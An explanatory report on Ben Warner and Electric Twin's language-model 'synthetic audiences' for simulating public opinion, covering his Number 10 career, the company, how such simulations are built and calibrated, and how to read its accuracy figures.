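# Ben Warner, Electric Twin and the use of AI to simulate public opinion for government

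## Ben Warner, Electric Twin and his case for simulated populations in government

Ben Warner is a British data scientist. From December 2019 to May 2021, through all three of England's Covid-19 lockdowns, he advised the UK prime minister on data. In 2023 he co-founded Electric Twin, a London company whose software predicts how a group of people would answer a question without asking them. He thinks government departments should use such predictions to test policies and messages before announcing them.

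The software uses language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, and so can answer a question as a given sort of person might. Electric Twin combines these models with survey data to make a synthetic population (the company usually says "synthetic audience"), a set of simulated people whose answers should match those of a real group. Much survey data now comes from opt-in panels, pools of volunteers who answer questionnaires online, usually for payment. These volunteers are not a random sample, so pollsters correct for this by weighting, or counting some respondents more than others. If graduates make up 40 per cent of the population but only 30 per cent of a panel, each graduate's answer counts for a third more and everyone else's for a seventh less.

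Weighting removes much of the disagreement between human surveys, but not all of it. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study that put the same questionnaire to 7,755 people in the UK through seven online sampling services. Voting intention differed by as much as 20 percentage points between services, and weighting removed more than 80 per cent of the differences in people's answers. Electric Twin paid for the study, and both its authors hold shares in the company. The finding still matters here because simulations are usually judged against human panels.

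### From physics to Downing Street

Warner spent ten years in experimental physics, working with a microscope that can study single molecules. In an interview with Kay-McClean in *How I work*, he says he wanted to learn about AI to use in his research, and then found that problems about human behaviour interested him more.

The fullest account of what followed is *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (Warner, 2023), his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. He says he joined Faculty, an AI firm co-founded by his brother Marc and then called ASI Data Science, in 2015. He led a data science team there and worked as a consultant on Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the EU in the 2016 referendum. In September 2019 he left for a polling job at Hanbury Strategy, a consultancy. His profile at the London School of Economics, where he is a visiting fellow, gives him a larger role in the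 campaign, describing him as the architect of Vote Leave's data and marketing strategy. It adds that his team's model of the December 2019 general election came within one seat of the result. The profile does not name the firm behind the model, and Warner had left Faculty three months before the vote, so this evidence does not justify crediting Faculty.

He started at Number 10 as a special adviser the day after that election, at the suggestion of Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's senior adviser. Special advisers normally do political work, but Warner has never belonged to the Conservative Party. His formal title was Chief Adviser to the Prime Minister on Digital and Data, though he discovered this only in early 2021 and never used it. He found nobody in the building who specialised in science, analytics, data or technology. That gap led to the creation of 10DS, the Number 10 data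 science unit, in 2020. Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, a 2026 interview, presents him as its sole founder. But Warner (2025), in *Second Witness Statement of Ben Warner (Module 9)*, says he set it up with others, and the Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Ben Henshall* names Henshall, an official, as one of them.

### The company

Warner's co-founder is Alex Cooper, a former military commander who ran mass testing at the Department of Health and Social Care. The two met while coordinating the pandemic response. Warner runs the technical side of the company, which has about 20 people and had raised $14 million by February 2026. According to Tech.eu's *Electric Twin expands AI audience platform with $14M round*, $10 million came from a round led by the venture capital firm Atomico and $4 million from an earlier round. The individual investors include the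 venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Louis Mosley, whom Startups Magazine identifies as the head of Palantir's UK and European business. Research Live's *Electric Twin raises $10m in funding round* adds that Michael Muthukrishna, a behavioural scientist at the LSE, is the company's scientific adviser.

The customers Electric Twin names are commercial, and include the mobile phone company Lebara and News UK, which has used the company's software to build a simulated readership for The Times. Warner has said that Nesta, a British innovation charity, could use synthetic audiences, without calling it a client. In its trade directory entry, Greenbook's *Electric Twin*, the company offers the product to marketing, insight and product teams.

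Electric Twin's best-known link to Whitehall is Simon Case, who was cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service, from 2020 to 2024. Government Transformation reports that he joined the company's board, but the Civil Service Commission's *Member of the Ethics Board, Electric Twin* (2026) describes a smaller role, an unpaid seat on an ethics board that meets about twice a year. Former senior officials need the Commission's advice before they take outside posts, and Case may not lobby the government for Electric Twin or advise the company on a government bid until 31 March 2027. He had worked with both founders in Number 10, and in Research Live's *Former UK Civil Service head to advise Electric Twin* he says that government decisions are so difficult because information about their likely consequences is weak.

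### Evidence that arrives too late

Warner told Government Transformation that once a proposal reaches Number 10, advisers have little time to comment on it. He gave the example of the Ten Point Plan for a Green Industrial Revolution, the climate programme that Boris Johnson's government published in 2020. While working on it, he kept meeting questions on which nobody had any survey data. Whenever he asked for some, he was told there was no time to get it.

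His papers from the period support his account. In October 2020 he wrote up a series of conversations about analysis during Covid and sent a draft to David Halpern, founder of the government's behavioural science team, the "Nudge Unit". Warner wrote that government organised its processes around decisions, so officials asked their questions too late for rigorous analysis. After moving into business, he made the same point to Kay-McClean, saying that analysts can produce great work that takes eight weeks, but it has no value if the decision has already been made.

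The same papers also contain a complaint by Warner that counts against his present product. In a September 2020 email, which he quotes to the Inquiry, he objected that teams tried to answer questions from whatever data they had instead of commissioning more. He cited the government's cancellation of a large population survey that summer as an example of the low investment that left it with little to draw on. A synthetic population also answers from existing data. Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, makes a related point in Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*. He argues that as AI makes inference cheaper, original data becomes more valuable, because a model will miss a shift of opinion in a group that nobody has interviewed.

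Warner does not propose to give up surveys. In his interview with Cullen (2025) in *Future Tested First*, he describes the product as a combination of traditional data collection and modern AI. For the Ten Point Plan, the alternative to a simulation was apparently nothing. That is a fair argument for using a quick prediction instead of a guess, provided the prediction misleads less often and does not become a reason to cancel the next survey.

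### The missing data on behaviour

During Covid, the Office for National Statistics ran an infection survey that showed how many people had the virus. Warner praises the survey, but he told Cullen that government failed to work out how people would react to a policy and which policies would produce the behaviour ministers wanted. With a tool like Electric Twin, he says, advisers could have tested ideas in seconds and taken the results to the prime minister.

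Some of this was on record well before Warner had a product to sell. In February 2021 Case chaired a meeting of senior scientists and officials to review a year of analysis. Warner helped to prepare the agenda, which listed five unanswered questions, including how people were actually behaving and how far policy affected this. He doubts that government ever properly answered any of the five. But he told the Inquiry in 2023 that the biggest absence throughout the pandemic was economic modelling. He has emphasised behaviour more in interviews since then, as the co-founder of a company that predicts it.

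The Rule of Six may be the sort of decision he has in mind, although he does not use it to argue for the product. As infections rose in late summer 2020, the government limited gatherings to six people, hoping that clearer communication might replace tighter restrictions. Warner thought this a poor decision because the rule removed the incentive to meet outdoors, where the virus spreads far less, and would soon look illogical to people who could sit in a pub between two other tables of six but could not have a seventh person at home, even a sleeping child. A simulated public might have predicted that people would find the rule silly. It is less clear that it could have predicted how many of them would move their gatherings indoors, because that is a matter of behaviour rather than an opinion that a survey can collect.

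Warner told Government Transformation that during the first lockdown his team used emergency procurement powers to buy survey data on public behaviour. By the second and third lockdowns someone had blocked that route, though he does not say who or why. He treats the episode as part of the case for synthetic audiences. It supports a standing budget for surveys at least as well, since that would have given his team real survey data.

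### Energy policy and the Treasury

Warner gives two present-day examples of departments that could use simulated populations. He says the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero could test policy ideas on a synthetic population to look for the version with the greatest impact and check for second-order effects, or unintended knock-on consequences. The Treasury cannot try out a tax in public because markets would react to the news, so, in his words, "they just have to land things and hope they work."

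The Treasury example is persuasive because a simulation can run inside the building, with no respondents to leak the question. However, it would estimate how households say they would respond to a measure, and would still not model the markets Warner mentions.

His energy example fits poorly with his own account of why people are hard to predict. He compares human behaviour to a murmuration of swallows, in which a bird on its own flies in a straight line and the swirling pattern appears only because many birds respond to one another. Second-order effects arise in the same way, when people react to what other people do. But he told Silver Bulletin that the product takes a large amount of data on, for instance, 5,000 people and predicts how they would respond to another question. As described, this method treats each person separately and does not model how they affect one another. The company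 may have ways of modelling interaction that Warner did not go into, and a department interested in second-order effects should ask to see them.

### His own warnings about models

One episode in Warner's evidence to the Inquiry is relevant to any official thinking of buying such a tool. In January 2021 a new team at Number 10 asked for a model of the epidemic that ministers and officials could run themselves with their own numbers. Warner opposed the "toy model", as people called it. Even the government's expert modellers, with very large and complex models, struggled to capture the real epidemic, and he thought a version simple enough for laypeople would give them false impressions. He wanted Angela McLean, who chaired the expert group, to explain the proper modelling to ministers. The Joint Biosecurity Centre, a government body that analysed Covid data, built the toy model anyway. Colleagues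 repeatedly assured Warner that nobody would base decisions on it, but it seemed to him that people did. McLean then complained that the Treasury had changed the model after she had checked its quality.

Electric Twin has a similar appeal. Warner describes to Cullen a "democratisation of insight" in which even junior staff can question a synthetic population and get a reply in seconds, without an expert present. In his second statement, Warner worried about joint models of the epidemic and the economy for a similar reason, fearing that people would be "placing too much trust in a set of models with unknown uncertainty."

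Unlike the toy model, a prediction of survey answers is something the company can check. It can keep some real answers out of the data, have the system predict them, and count the misses. That measures the uncertainty for questions like those in the test, but a minister's question about a policy that nobody has yet proposed may not be much like them.

### An addition or a replacement

Warner's claims for the tool vary between interviews. In October 2025 he told Cullen that existing research methods are slow and expensive, whereas Electric Twin lets an organisation be "faster, and with the same accuracy." To Kay-McClean he described synthetic audiences as "an additional tool in most cases, rather than a replacement." In July 2026, commenting on the study his company had funded, he said that the approach could be trusted for "exploratory and iterative audience research". Published figures for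 the product's speed also differ. In February 2026 CMOtech UK reported the company's claim to be 10,000 times faster than traditional methods, and Government Transformation later gave the figure as 100,000 times, alongside an accuracy of 96 per cent.

The modest version suits a company that tries twenty slogans on a simulation and then tests the best two on real customers, but it doesn't suit Warner's examples from government. There was no time for a survey on the Ten Point Plan, and Warner says the Treasury cannot run one without moving markets. In both cases, the simulation would have been the only evidence of public reaction. It would therefore replace surveys where Warner thinks government needs the tool most, and the stronger claim about accuracy would have to be true.

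### Polls and elections

Warner was supposed to improve Number 10's use of polling when he arrived, but Covid ended that plan. He now makes only modest claims about elections. The notes to a podcast interview, The Business of AI's *From No.10 to Next-Gen AI*, include political engagement among the things his methods might predict. He told Silver Bulletin in 2026 that the system "is not a crystal ball" and that other data would probably not beat asking people how they will vote. He did think it would help with turnout modelling, which estimates which respondents will actually vote. He was critical of one American pollster's decision to add 114 simulated respondents to 373 real ones. He sees polls and simulations as different tools that should not be used for each other's jobs.

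Most pollsters who spoke to Silver Bulletin would go further and keep simulations out of politics. They argue that a simulation only predicts what a poll would find, while a poll collects new information. Natalie Jackson of the polling firm GQR Insights doubts that a machine would find the people in Arizona and Nevada who voted in 2024 for both Donald Trump and wider abortion rights. Unexpected combinations of views matter to officials too, because a policy can fail with a group that nobody in the department suspected existed.

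### Selling to Whitehall

Warner says he "really desperately" wants to help government but that the buying process gets in the way. A supplier has to win a place on procurement frameworks, the lists departments buy from, and fill in so many documents that "there's almost a whole industry just to get in". He thinks the system has stopped trusting civil servants to spend their budgets well.

Warner has an obvious interest in the matter, but he may still be right, and plenty of small suppliers would say the same. However, his own evidence to the Inquiry gives a reason for caution. He said the Treasury was severely short of specialists in science, advanced analytics, technology and data, and recommended a small team there to make it "a more intelligent customer". A department without such specialists has little except its procurement process to protect it from buying a model it cannot assess.

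Press coverage of Electric Twin mentions no contract with a UK government department, but small awards often go unreported. The government's public contract registers are the place to check.

### Influence, consent and passing simulation off as opinion

Government Transformation put to Warner a warning from researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute that behavioural science in the hands of government could "diminish choice". The warning probably comes from the institute's *Should we worry about the government nudging us with personalised advertising*, which makes the narrower argument that when public bodies target online advertising at people based on their browsing, the advertising lacks transparency and can conceal manipulation. Simulated populations do not target anybody, but they make it easier to find out which wording moves which group, and a department could use the result in that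 kind of campaign. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages may still be able to pick out the most damaging ones from an existing list.

Warner replied that anyone who works on understanding humans must realise how deeply people care about the subject, and that "you're always thinking about the ethics of things." He then pointed to Case, who has sat with a prime minister through hard choices. In this answer, Warner appealed to the character of the people involved, but did not say which requests the company would turn down, whether a government customer would have to tell the public it had tested messages in this way, or whether an unpaid board that meets about twice a year could stop a project.

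The other objection concerns honesty about where a number came from. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported what a majority of people thought of their doctors and nurses, but the responses came from language models run by Aaru, an American competitor of Electric Twin. Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* recounts that Axios had to add a correction. The American pollsters' association, AAPOR, has since written a rule for such cases, though its code has no authority over British government departments. Under the ethics code (AAPOR, 2026), simulated respondents are not research participants, and anyone who includes them in a study of public opinion must identify them as the product of AI. The words "poll" and "survey" imply human respondents, and AAPOR's *Proposed Code for member review* (2026) states that neither word should be used for AI-generated data.

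Warner accepts the distinction between a poll and a model, so he should have no objection to the labelling, but an argument about legitimacy remains. Verian, a research company with an interest in the matter because it sells surveys, says that simulated samples cannot replace the legitimacy of real answers where research informs public policy. People who answer a government survey have a small say in the decision, even if the minister ignores it, but they have none when a model predicts their answers, however good the prediction. If the figure appears only in a private briefing, they will never know that it was used in place of their answers.

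## How a synthetic population is built and questioned

Electric Twin has said more about what goes into its synthetic audiences than about how it builds them. On Greenbook, the company lists a client's customer data, language models and social science research as inputs, and promises to check each audience against real survey data before it goes live. The language models belong to other firms, according to Proskauer (2026), the law firm that advised Atomico on AI when Atomico invested in Electric Twin. neuroflash, a competitor, reports that Electric Twin tested its accuracy on 11,000 personas, or descriptions of individual simulated people, and kept the test data strictly separate. These accounts don't give the wording of a persona or explain how the company uses social science research and whether it corrects the answers.

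Academic researchers have published the general method in far more detail. Electric Twin may do some of it differently, but an official can still ask any supplier what it does at each step.

### An older kind of synthetic population

British policymakers already have access to a synthetic population built without a language model. SIPHER, a consortium of researchers, policymakers and public health groups, made it from Understanding Society, a household survey that has followed the same people since 2009. The SIPHER Consortium's *User Guide* explains that an algorithm fills small areas with copies of survey respondents, searching for the mix that best fits official totals on eight traits, including age and sex, education, health and housing tenure. Each respondent is copied into about 2,000 areas on average. The resulting file has about 52 million rows, one for each synthetic adult in Great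 Britain. The UK Data Service, which distributes the file, suggests using it to model how a policy would affect different groups and areas.

Every answer in the file came from a real respondent to Understanding Society, so the file contains nothing on questions that weren't in that survey. The file is also weak on opinions. The consortium has very high confidence in the eight matched traits, but classes most opinions and beliefs as "unknown, potentially possible", because nobody knows how closely they follow those traits. The file is poorly suited to studying homelessness, prisons or nursing homes, which the survey covers badly.

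A language model can produce an answer to a question that no survey has included, but the user then has no assurance that a real person ever gave that answer.

### Choosing the group and finding real answers

A department that wants to know how many adults would back a grant scheme for heat pumps must first decide whether it means all adults, homeowners or people with gas boilers. The simulated group must then match the real one exactly. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated teenagers who were all 19 with a survey age band of 10 to 19. A comparison with real 19-year-olds showed that the age mismatch had caused about half of the apparent error for teenagers with one language model and a quarter with another.

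The builder then needs real answers from members of the group. Sawtooth Software, which sells survey software, warns in a set of slides that builders often reuse a convenience sample or data left over from an earlier study, and advises buyers to ask whether anyone cherry-picked it. Old data costs less but becomes outdated. Even SIPHER's population for 2019 to 2021 relies on the 2011 census for seven of its eight traits. Cynthia Vega of the research company Kantar, interviewed for Digiday's *WTF are synthetic audiences?*, says that builders need to refresh their data from time to time because people's views change. Answers about heating collected before a jump in gas prices, for example, could badly mislead the department.

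Kinzinger (2026) built simulated respondents from a long-running German household survey and concluded that results now depend mainly on the number of survey answers supplied for each person, the choice of model and a few decisions about how the respondents are built. The best combination reached 78.8 per cent accuracy on held-out data.

### Writing the personas

A persona is usually a template that the builder fills in from the survey. A thin one might describe a 52-year-old homeowner in Leeds who votes Labour. The model then relies mostly on what it has learned about such people, and tends to give them all the same opinion. A richer persona includes the person's answers to dozens or hundreds of earlier questions. If all the answers come from one real individual, researchers call the persona a digital twin.

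Twin-2K-500, a public dataset, covers 2,058 Americans who each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions. Its creators made digital twins of them in thirteen ways. Some versions contained a participant's full survey answers, others contained a short summary, and one contained only 14 demographic facts.

Electric Twin's personas may not be digital twins in this sense. Digiday reports that the personas in synthetic audiences are built from probabilistic data rather than real people's personal information. This is better for privacy, but no one can check a persona against a particular person, so a buyer can only compare groups of personas with groups of people.

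### Putting the question to the model

For each persona, the software sends the model the description, the question and the possible answers. The wording of the question and the order of the options can change the model's answers, according to research cited in slides from a presentation at the US National Academies. People's answers shift too, so a good simulation should shift by about as much. The models in the Korean study were sensitive to framing, but no human group saw both versions, so the study could not show whether people would have shifted as much. A department can at least ask its heat-pump question in several fair wordings. If support ranges from 41 to 52 per cent across those wordings, it should not report a single figure.

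Models can also take a question too literally. Vega asked a digital twin whether it drank alcohol in the morning. The twin said yes, and later explained that it might drink at a morning wedding. A person answering quickly would probably have said no. Kinzinger tried having the model reason before it answered, which improved the ranking of respondents but left accuracy unchanged.

### Turning the outputs into a percentage

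The simplest way to get a percentage is to take one answer from each persona and count. The builder can also ask each persona the same question several times and average the results. With either method, the answers tend to bunch together. In *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two-thirds of the simulated viewers gave the film *Toy Story* four stars and none gave it five, although a quarter of the real viewers gave it five. On a policy question, the same fault would hide the people with the strongest feelings, who are often the ones a minister hears from.

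Running more personas doesn't remove the model's bias. A larger random poll is more precise because each new respondent adds information about the public, while an extra persona adds information about the model. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* points out that even an infinite number of predictions would leave the bias in place. A margin of error calculated as if 10,000 personas were people therefore means very little.

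The answers then need weighting, as they would in a poll. In the heat-pump example, which uses invented figures throughout, 40 per cent of the simulated homeowners and 60 per cent of the simulated renters back the scheme. If the builder made equal numbers of each, a plain count gives 50 per cent support. But homeowners are 65 per cent of the public and renters 35 per cent, so the overall figure for support, called the topline, is 0.65 × 40 + 0.35 × 60 = 47 per cent.

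Weighting corrects only the mix of people. Lagonsin reports that researchers in the Electric Twin-funded study weighted by age, gender, education and voting history, which is sensible. But if only 30 per cent of real homeowners back the scheme, true support is 40.5 per cent, and weighting by housing tenure will not correct an estimate of 47 per cent.

### Correcting known errors

A supplier that has compared earlier predictions with real results can use the errors to correct the next prediction, which is called calibration. For example, if past predictions overstated support for policies by 5 points on average, the supplier would subtract 5 points from a new prediction of 47 per cent and report 42 per cent.

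That is right only if the new policy resembles the old ones. The simulation may have overstated support by 10 points for schemes that cost households nothing and been accurate for schemes in which they paid a share. The average error would still be 5 points, but correcting by 5 would be wrong for both kinds. The corrected figure should be 37 per cent if the heat pumps are free and 47 if households pay a share. Changing the language model can also make the correction wrong. In the Korean study, the simulated percentages missed the real ones by 14 to 19 points on average, and each model had its own consistent bias, so a supplier that switches models needs to measure the error again.

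Spotify's engineers tried a linear correction on data from Upworthy, a website that had tested many headlines on its readers. They fitted the correction to some of the experiments and applied it to others, where the corrected effects still differed from the human ones.

SYN-DIGITS is a more careful method for a question that no human has yet answered. It needs answers to a set of old questions from a group of real people and from their digital twins. The twins also answer the new question. SYN-DIGITS uses those new answers only to learn how the new question relates to the old ones, whereas a raw simulation would report the twins' answers directly.

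For the heat-pump scheme, the old questions might cover energy bills, trust in government grants and worry about the climate. Call a twin's answers to them x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₘ. The method looks for a rule of the form

new answer ≈ b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

that works across all the twins. In the version that did best most often, ridge regression, the computer chooses the weights b to make the squared errors small, with a penalty on large weights so that the rule doesn't lean on one or two questions. It then puts each real person's answers to the old questions into the same rule. The twins may be wrong about how worried people are by their bills. As long as they are right about how that worry goes with support for heat pumps, the prediction can still be good.

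Fan and colleagues first tried this on film ratings from 500 people, treating each of 250 films in turn as new. The correlation between predicted and real ratings (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation) was 0.35 for the raw twins. It rose to 0.41 when the researchers gave the model each person's real ratings of the other films, and to 0.52 with calibration. So most of the gain came from how the method used the real ratings.

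The results on Twin-2K-500 were less encouraging, with individual predictions still weak after correction. The best calibration method improved on the raw twins in all thirteen versions, but the highest correlation it reached was 0.30. The model that reached it had extra training on 500 participants' answers, and its raw predictions had been the worst of all, with a correlation of 0.06.

Officials usually want percentages for a group, and often have only published percentages from old surveys. In that case, the researchers change how much each twin counts and add dummy respondents who always pick the same option. They adjust the mixture until it comes close to the known results on the old questions, then apply it to the new question. They tested this calibration on 489 American survey questions with five possible answers each. On average, 33 per cent of the simulated answers would have had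 to move to another option to match the real result before calibration, and 17 per cent afterwards.

Halving the error is an achievement, but 17 per cent is still a lot of misplaced answers. In the same test, a mixture of dummy respondents alone easily beat the uncalibrated twins, missing by 23 per cent even though it predicts the same percentages for every question. The twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. Still, any supplier should be able to show that its product beats a forecast that stays the same whatever the question.

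Fan and colleagues warn that calibration cannot fix a simulation whose answers are unrelated to the people it represents. They also recommend that important decisions still be based on human data.

### The holdout test

What a holdout test shows depends on which real answers the builder kept out of the data for the system to predict.

The builder can test the system by holding out some of the respondents, such as a tenth. The system may still have everyone else's answers to the same questions, and could score well by repeating their average. This tests whether it can reproduce a group's known opinions. An official with a new policy needs to know whether it can predict opinion on a question it has no answers to, so the builder has to hold out whole questions. Fan and colleagues did this with each question in turn.

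Even then the test can be too easy. Surveys tend to ask several similar questions, and predicting support for heat-pump grants isn't much of a test if the data includes support for insulation grants. The published results may also have been in the language model's training data. Holding out every question on home energy would be fairer, and using a survey conducted after the synthetic population was built would be fairer still.

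### The Times

The best-documented use of Electric Twin is at The Times. Tracy Yaverbaun, general manager of The Times and Sunday Times, described it at a conference in autumn 2025, and Digiday's *How The Times is using AI to model synthetic focus groups* published the highlights. The work had begun about nine months earlier. The newspaper took a panel of readers from its database of 642,000 subscribers, and Electric Twin made a simulated copy. Electric Twin's staff spent months with the paper's data and research teams, asking the simulation the same questions the paper asked its readers. They also built a simulated panel of the wider British news-reading public.

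The Times tested the copy using what Yaverbaun called a "10% holdout group on our own audience". It scored 0.918, which she rounded to 92 per cent and compared with 93 per cent for ordinary research. The published highlights do not give the measure, the number of questions or the source of the 93 per cent. Research Live's opinion piece *Your synthetic audience will agree with you* interprets the holdout as a tenth of the audience, which fits her wording. If so, the test held out people rather than questions, and the score may be weak evidence of how well the copy answers new questions.

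The newspaper used the simulation to help name a business podcast. Of the four names it tested, "The Business" did well with the reader panel and even better with the listeners the paper wanted to attract. When it asked what would make people more engaged with The Times, loyal readers were sceptical about AI, while potential readers wanted summaries, AI explainers and more video. Digiday's *News UK turns The Times' first-party data into synthetic audiences for advertisers* reports that the marketing team also used the simulation to choose topics, a name and a visual style for a parenting channel.

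The most consequential case was "bonus accounts", which let subscribers share access with three friends or relatives. The newspaper already planned to introduce them, but the simulation helped make them the top priority. Subscribers who use them are now more likely to stay than comparable subscribers who don't. This is weak evidence for the simulation, since people who share a newspaper probably like it more to begin with.

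News UK opened a version to advertisers in April 2026, according to Advanced Television's *News UK launches Times ExplorAItion tool* (2026). Research Live's *Electric Twin and The Times partner on synthetic audiences* lists its data as reader panels, subscriber behaviour with personal details removed, engagement figures and industry audience data. News UK has also run a nationally representative survey for it, according to The Current's *How The Times is using AI-generated audiences to reshape media planning*. Charlie Celino, a commercial director at News UK, told The Current that human research remains the "gold standard". Electric Twin's Alex Cooper thinks simulation could become more accurate than asking people, because what they do differs from what they say. He may be right where a client has good records of behaviour, but a holdout test against survey answers can't show this, because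 it counts any difference from those answers as an error.

### From subscribers to a whole country

The Times knows who its subscribers are and what they read, and it asks them mostly about its own products. A government has no such records of what every adult thinks or does, and its questions range from heating to war. It would have to start from surveys, which miss some of the people its policies affect most. The choice of group also matters. The newspaper's loyal readers and the wider public wanted different things, and the reported score of 0.918 is for the readers.

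Government has the advantage of good census totals for weighting and of large surveys that it helps to fund, such as Understanding Society. Simulation may also help with groups too small for a survey to reach. The Korean study had poor results overall, but calibrated personas brought some benefit where real samples were tiny or a group had no respondents. For one of the two models, this benefit disappeared when the researchers left out teenagers.

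The Times could also put the same question to its real panel and to the simulation, and see at once where the answers differed. A department could do the same with questions about heat pumps, but the Treasury could not ask a real panel about a tax it has to keep secret. It would have to correct the simulation using older questions about measures that were already public.

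## How to read Electric Twin's accuracy figures

The "96 per cent accurate" figure for Electric Twin measures how close a predicted set of percentages is to the real set, not how many answers in every 100 are right. The company's listing on Greenbook gives the figure more exactly as "Up to 96% (1-MAE)", meaning one minus the mean absolute error. A high score on this measure is easier to get than it sounds.

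### What the score measures

MAE stands for mean absolute error. For a question with k possible answers, it is the average gap between the predicted percentage p and the real percentage r, ignoring whether the prediction was too high or too low:

MAE = (|p₁ − r₁| + |p₂ − r₂| + … + |pₖ − rₖ|) / k

The score is 100 per cent minus this average. Suppose a department wants to know what people think of a new parking levy.

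| | Strongly support | Support | Neither | Oppose | Strongly oppose | 1-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | |
| Prediction | 14% | 24% | 26% | 22% | 14% | 96.8% |
| Blind guess | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 94% |

The prediction misses by 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1 points, an average of 3.2, so it scores 96.8 per cent, which is higher than the company's headline figure. It would still have misled the minister, because it shows 38 per cent of people supporting the levy and 36 per cent opposing it, when 30 per cent support it and 40 per cent oppose it. Each error is small, but both errors on the support side are overestimates, so together they overstate support by 8 points.

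The blind guess gives every answer an equal share, using no knowledge of parking or the public. Its average error on this question is 6 points, so it scores 94 per cent, only six points below a perfect score. The prediction removed a little under half of the blind guess's error, and this comparison is more informative than the percentage score.

Questions with more answer options also produce higher scores. The gaps on any question add up to at most 200 points, and the formula divides them by the number of options. A forecast that puts everybody under answers nobody chose scores zero on a yes/no question, 60 per cent on a question with five options and 80 per cent on one with ten.

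### What to compare it with

A score therefore needs a baseline, which is the score a simple method would get on the same questions. The baseline can be high. On the 489 American survey questions that Fan and colleagues used to test calibration, the unvarying mixture of dummy respondents scores about 91 per cent when converted to 1-MAE. Their uncalibrated digital twins score about 87, and the calibrated twins about 93. A score of 96 would be very good on those questions but might mean little on an easier set. Greenbook's listing gives no baseline for Electric Twin's questions.

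Baselines can also show whether the expensive part of a product improves its accuracy. Toubia (2025) reports 19 studies in which a representative American panel and its digital twins answered the same questions. The twins were 75 per cent accurate, but personas containing only demographic facts did just as well. Detailed personal data did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's, but only to about 0.2.

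An even simpler baseline is to ask a language model for the percentages directly, without any personas. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating people from demographic personas produced three times the error of asking directly. Prolific sells access to human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but any department could repeat the comparison in an afternoon.

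### From one question to an average

A company can combine results from many questions by averaging the gaps within each question and then averaging across questions, as Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes. It could instead pool the gaps for all answers to all questions, which gives more weight to questions with more answer options.

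The choice can change the score considerably. For example, a test might consist of one yes/no question, with an error of 10 points on each answer, and one question with ten answers, with an error of 1 point on each. Averaging by question gives an error of 5.5 points and a score of 94.5 per cent. Pooling all twelve answers gives an error of 2.5 points and a score of 97.5 per cent. Both methods are legitimate, and Electric Twin does not specify in its listing which one it uses.

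Either kind of average can hide a bad miss. If a system misses nine questions by 3 points and a tenth by 18, it scores 95.5 per cent overall. The minister's question may well be most like the tenth, since familiar questions are easier to predict. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight, which sells human survey data, describes a simulation that came within about 2 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Errors can also be larger within groups than in the overall result, so an official should ask for results question by question and group by group.

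### The test on 11,000 personas

Electric Twin gives its own account of its accuracy in a blog post, "How Accurate Are Synthetic Audiences?". Two competitors that have summarised the post, neuroflash and Artificial Societies, both report a 1-MAE of 95.5 per cent, and neuroflash treats the advertised 96 as that figure rounded up. The words "up to" on Greenbook don't quite fit that reading, because they suggest a best result instead of an average.

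The 11,000 personas in the test came from UK and US populations. The score's reliability depends more on the number of questions they answered, which neither competitor gives. Greenbook's listing mentions 50,000 evaluations, but it is unclear whether an evaluation is a question or one persona's answer to it. neuroflash refers to "held-out personas", which may mean that Electric Twin withheld people rather than questions. As with The Times, that would be the easier test, though a rival's paraphrase is weak evidence for it.

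Both competitors also report 92 per cent on a second measure, NDAM, which they call stricter, but neither defines it or spells out the abbreviation. When the same people answered the same questions twice, they reportedly scored about 94 per cent. This is sensible to measure because people don't always repeat their own answers, and a prediction can't be expected to be more accurate than that.

Whether two points short of that ceiling is nearly perfect depends on what a blind guess would score on NDAM. If a guess scores 60 per cent, Electric Twin has covered almost all the distance between guessing and the human ceiling, but if a guess scores 88 per cent, it has covered two-thirds. NDAM's definition would also show whether it compares individuals or groups. This matters because a ceiling taken from individuals would be too low for a group. A group's percentages are usually much more consistent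 than its members' answers, since people who change their answers in opposite directions cancel each other out.

Digiday reported scores for The Times of 0.918 for the simulation and 93 per cent for ordinary research. These look more like NDAM than 1-MAE, but this is a guess. On 1-MAE, 0.918 would mean an average error of more than 8 points.

Electric Twin's competitors measure accuracy differently, so the companies cannot be ranked by their published figures. neuroflash claims 85 to 98 per cent accuracy in customer pilots, and Artificial Societies claims 86 per cent "distribution accuracy" against 1,000 real surveys.

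### The comparison with human panels

Electric Twin's post also gave 1-MAE scores for human samples. According to neuroflash, opt-in panels scored 97.5 per cent and Prolific 96. River samples, which recruit people through online advertisements for a single survey, scored 93 to 94. MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, scored 93.

Converting these scores to errors makes the differences clearer. The opt-in panels were off by 2.5 points on average and Electric Twin by 4.5, so the simulation's error was nearly twice as large. It did better than the river samples and MTurk, which were off by 6 or 7 points. In a separate comparison with eight human methods and more than 8,000 respondents, the simulation had an average error of 5 points, and Alex Cooper called its predictions "indistinguishable from conventional research." His description is fair for a comparison with the average online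 sample, but it somewhat overstates the simulation's accuracy relative to a good panel.

neuroflash does not identify the "real" answers behind the human scores. They could be official statistics, a high-quality survey or simply other online samples, and a panel that matches other panels has passed a much easier test than one that matches a census.

### The July 2026 study

Michael Muthukrishna and Ben Warner wrote the Electric Twin-funded study of seven sampling services. It also compared the company's synthetic audience with the human samples, which had about 1,100 people each. Two of the services were ordinary opt-in panels and one was Prolific. Two were aggregators, which draw respondents from many sources, and two were river samples from Facebook and Instagram.

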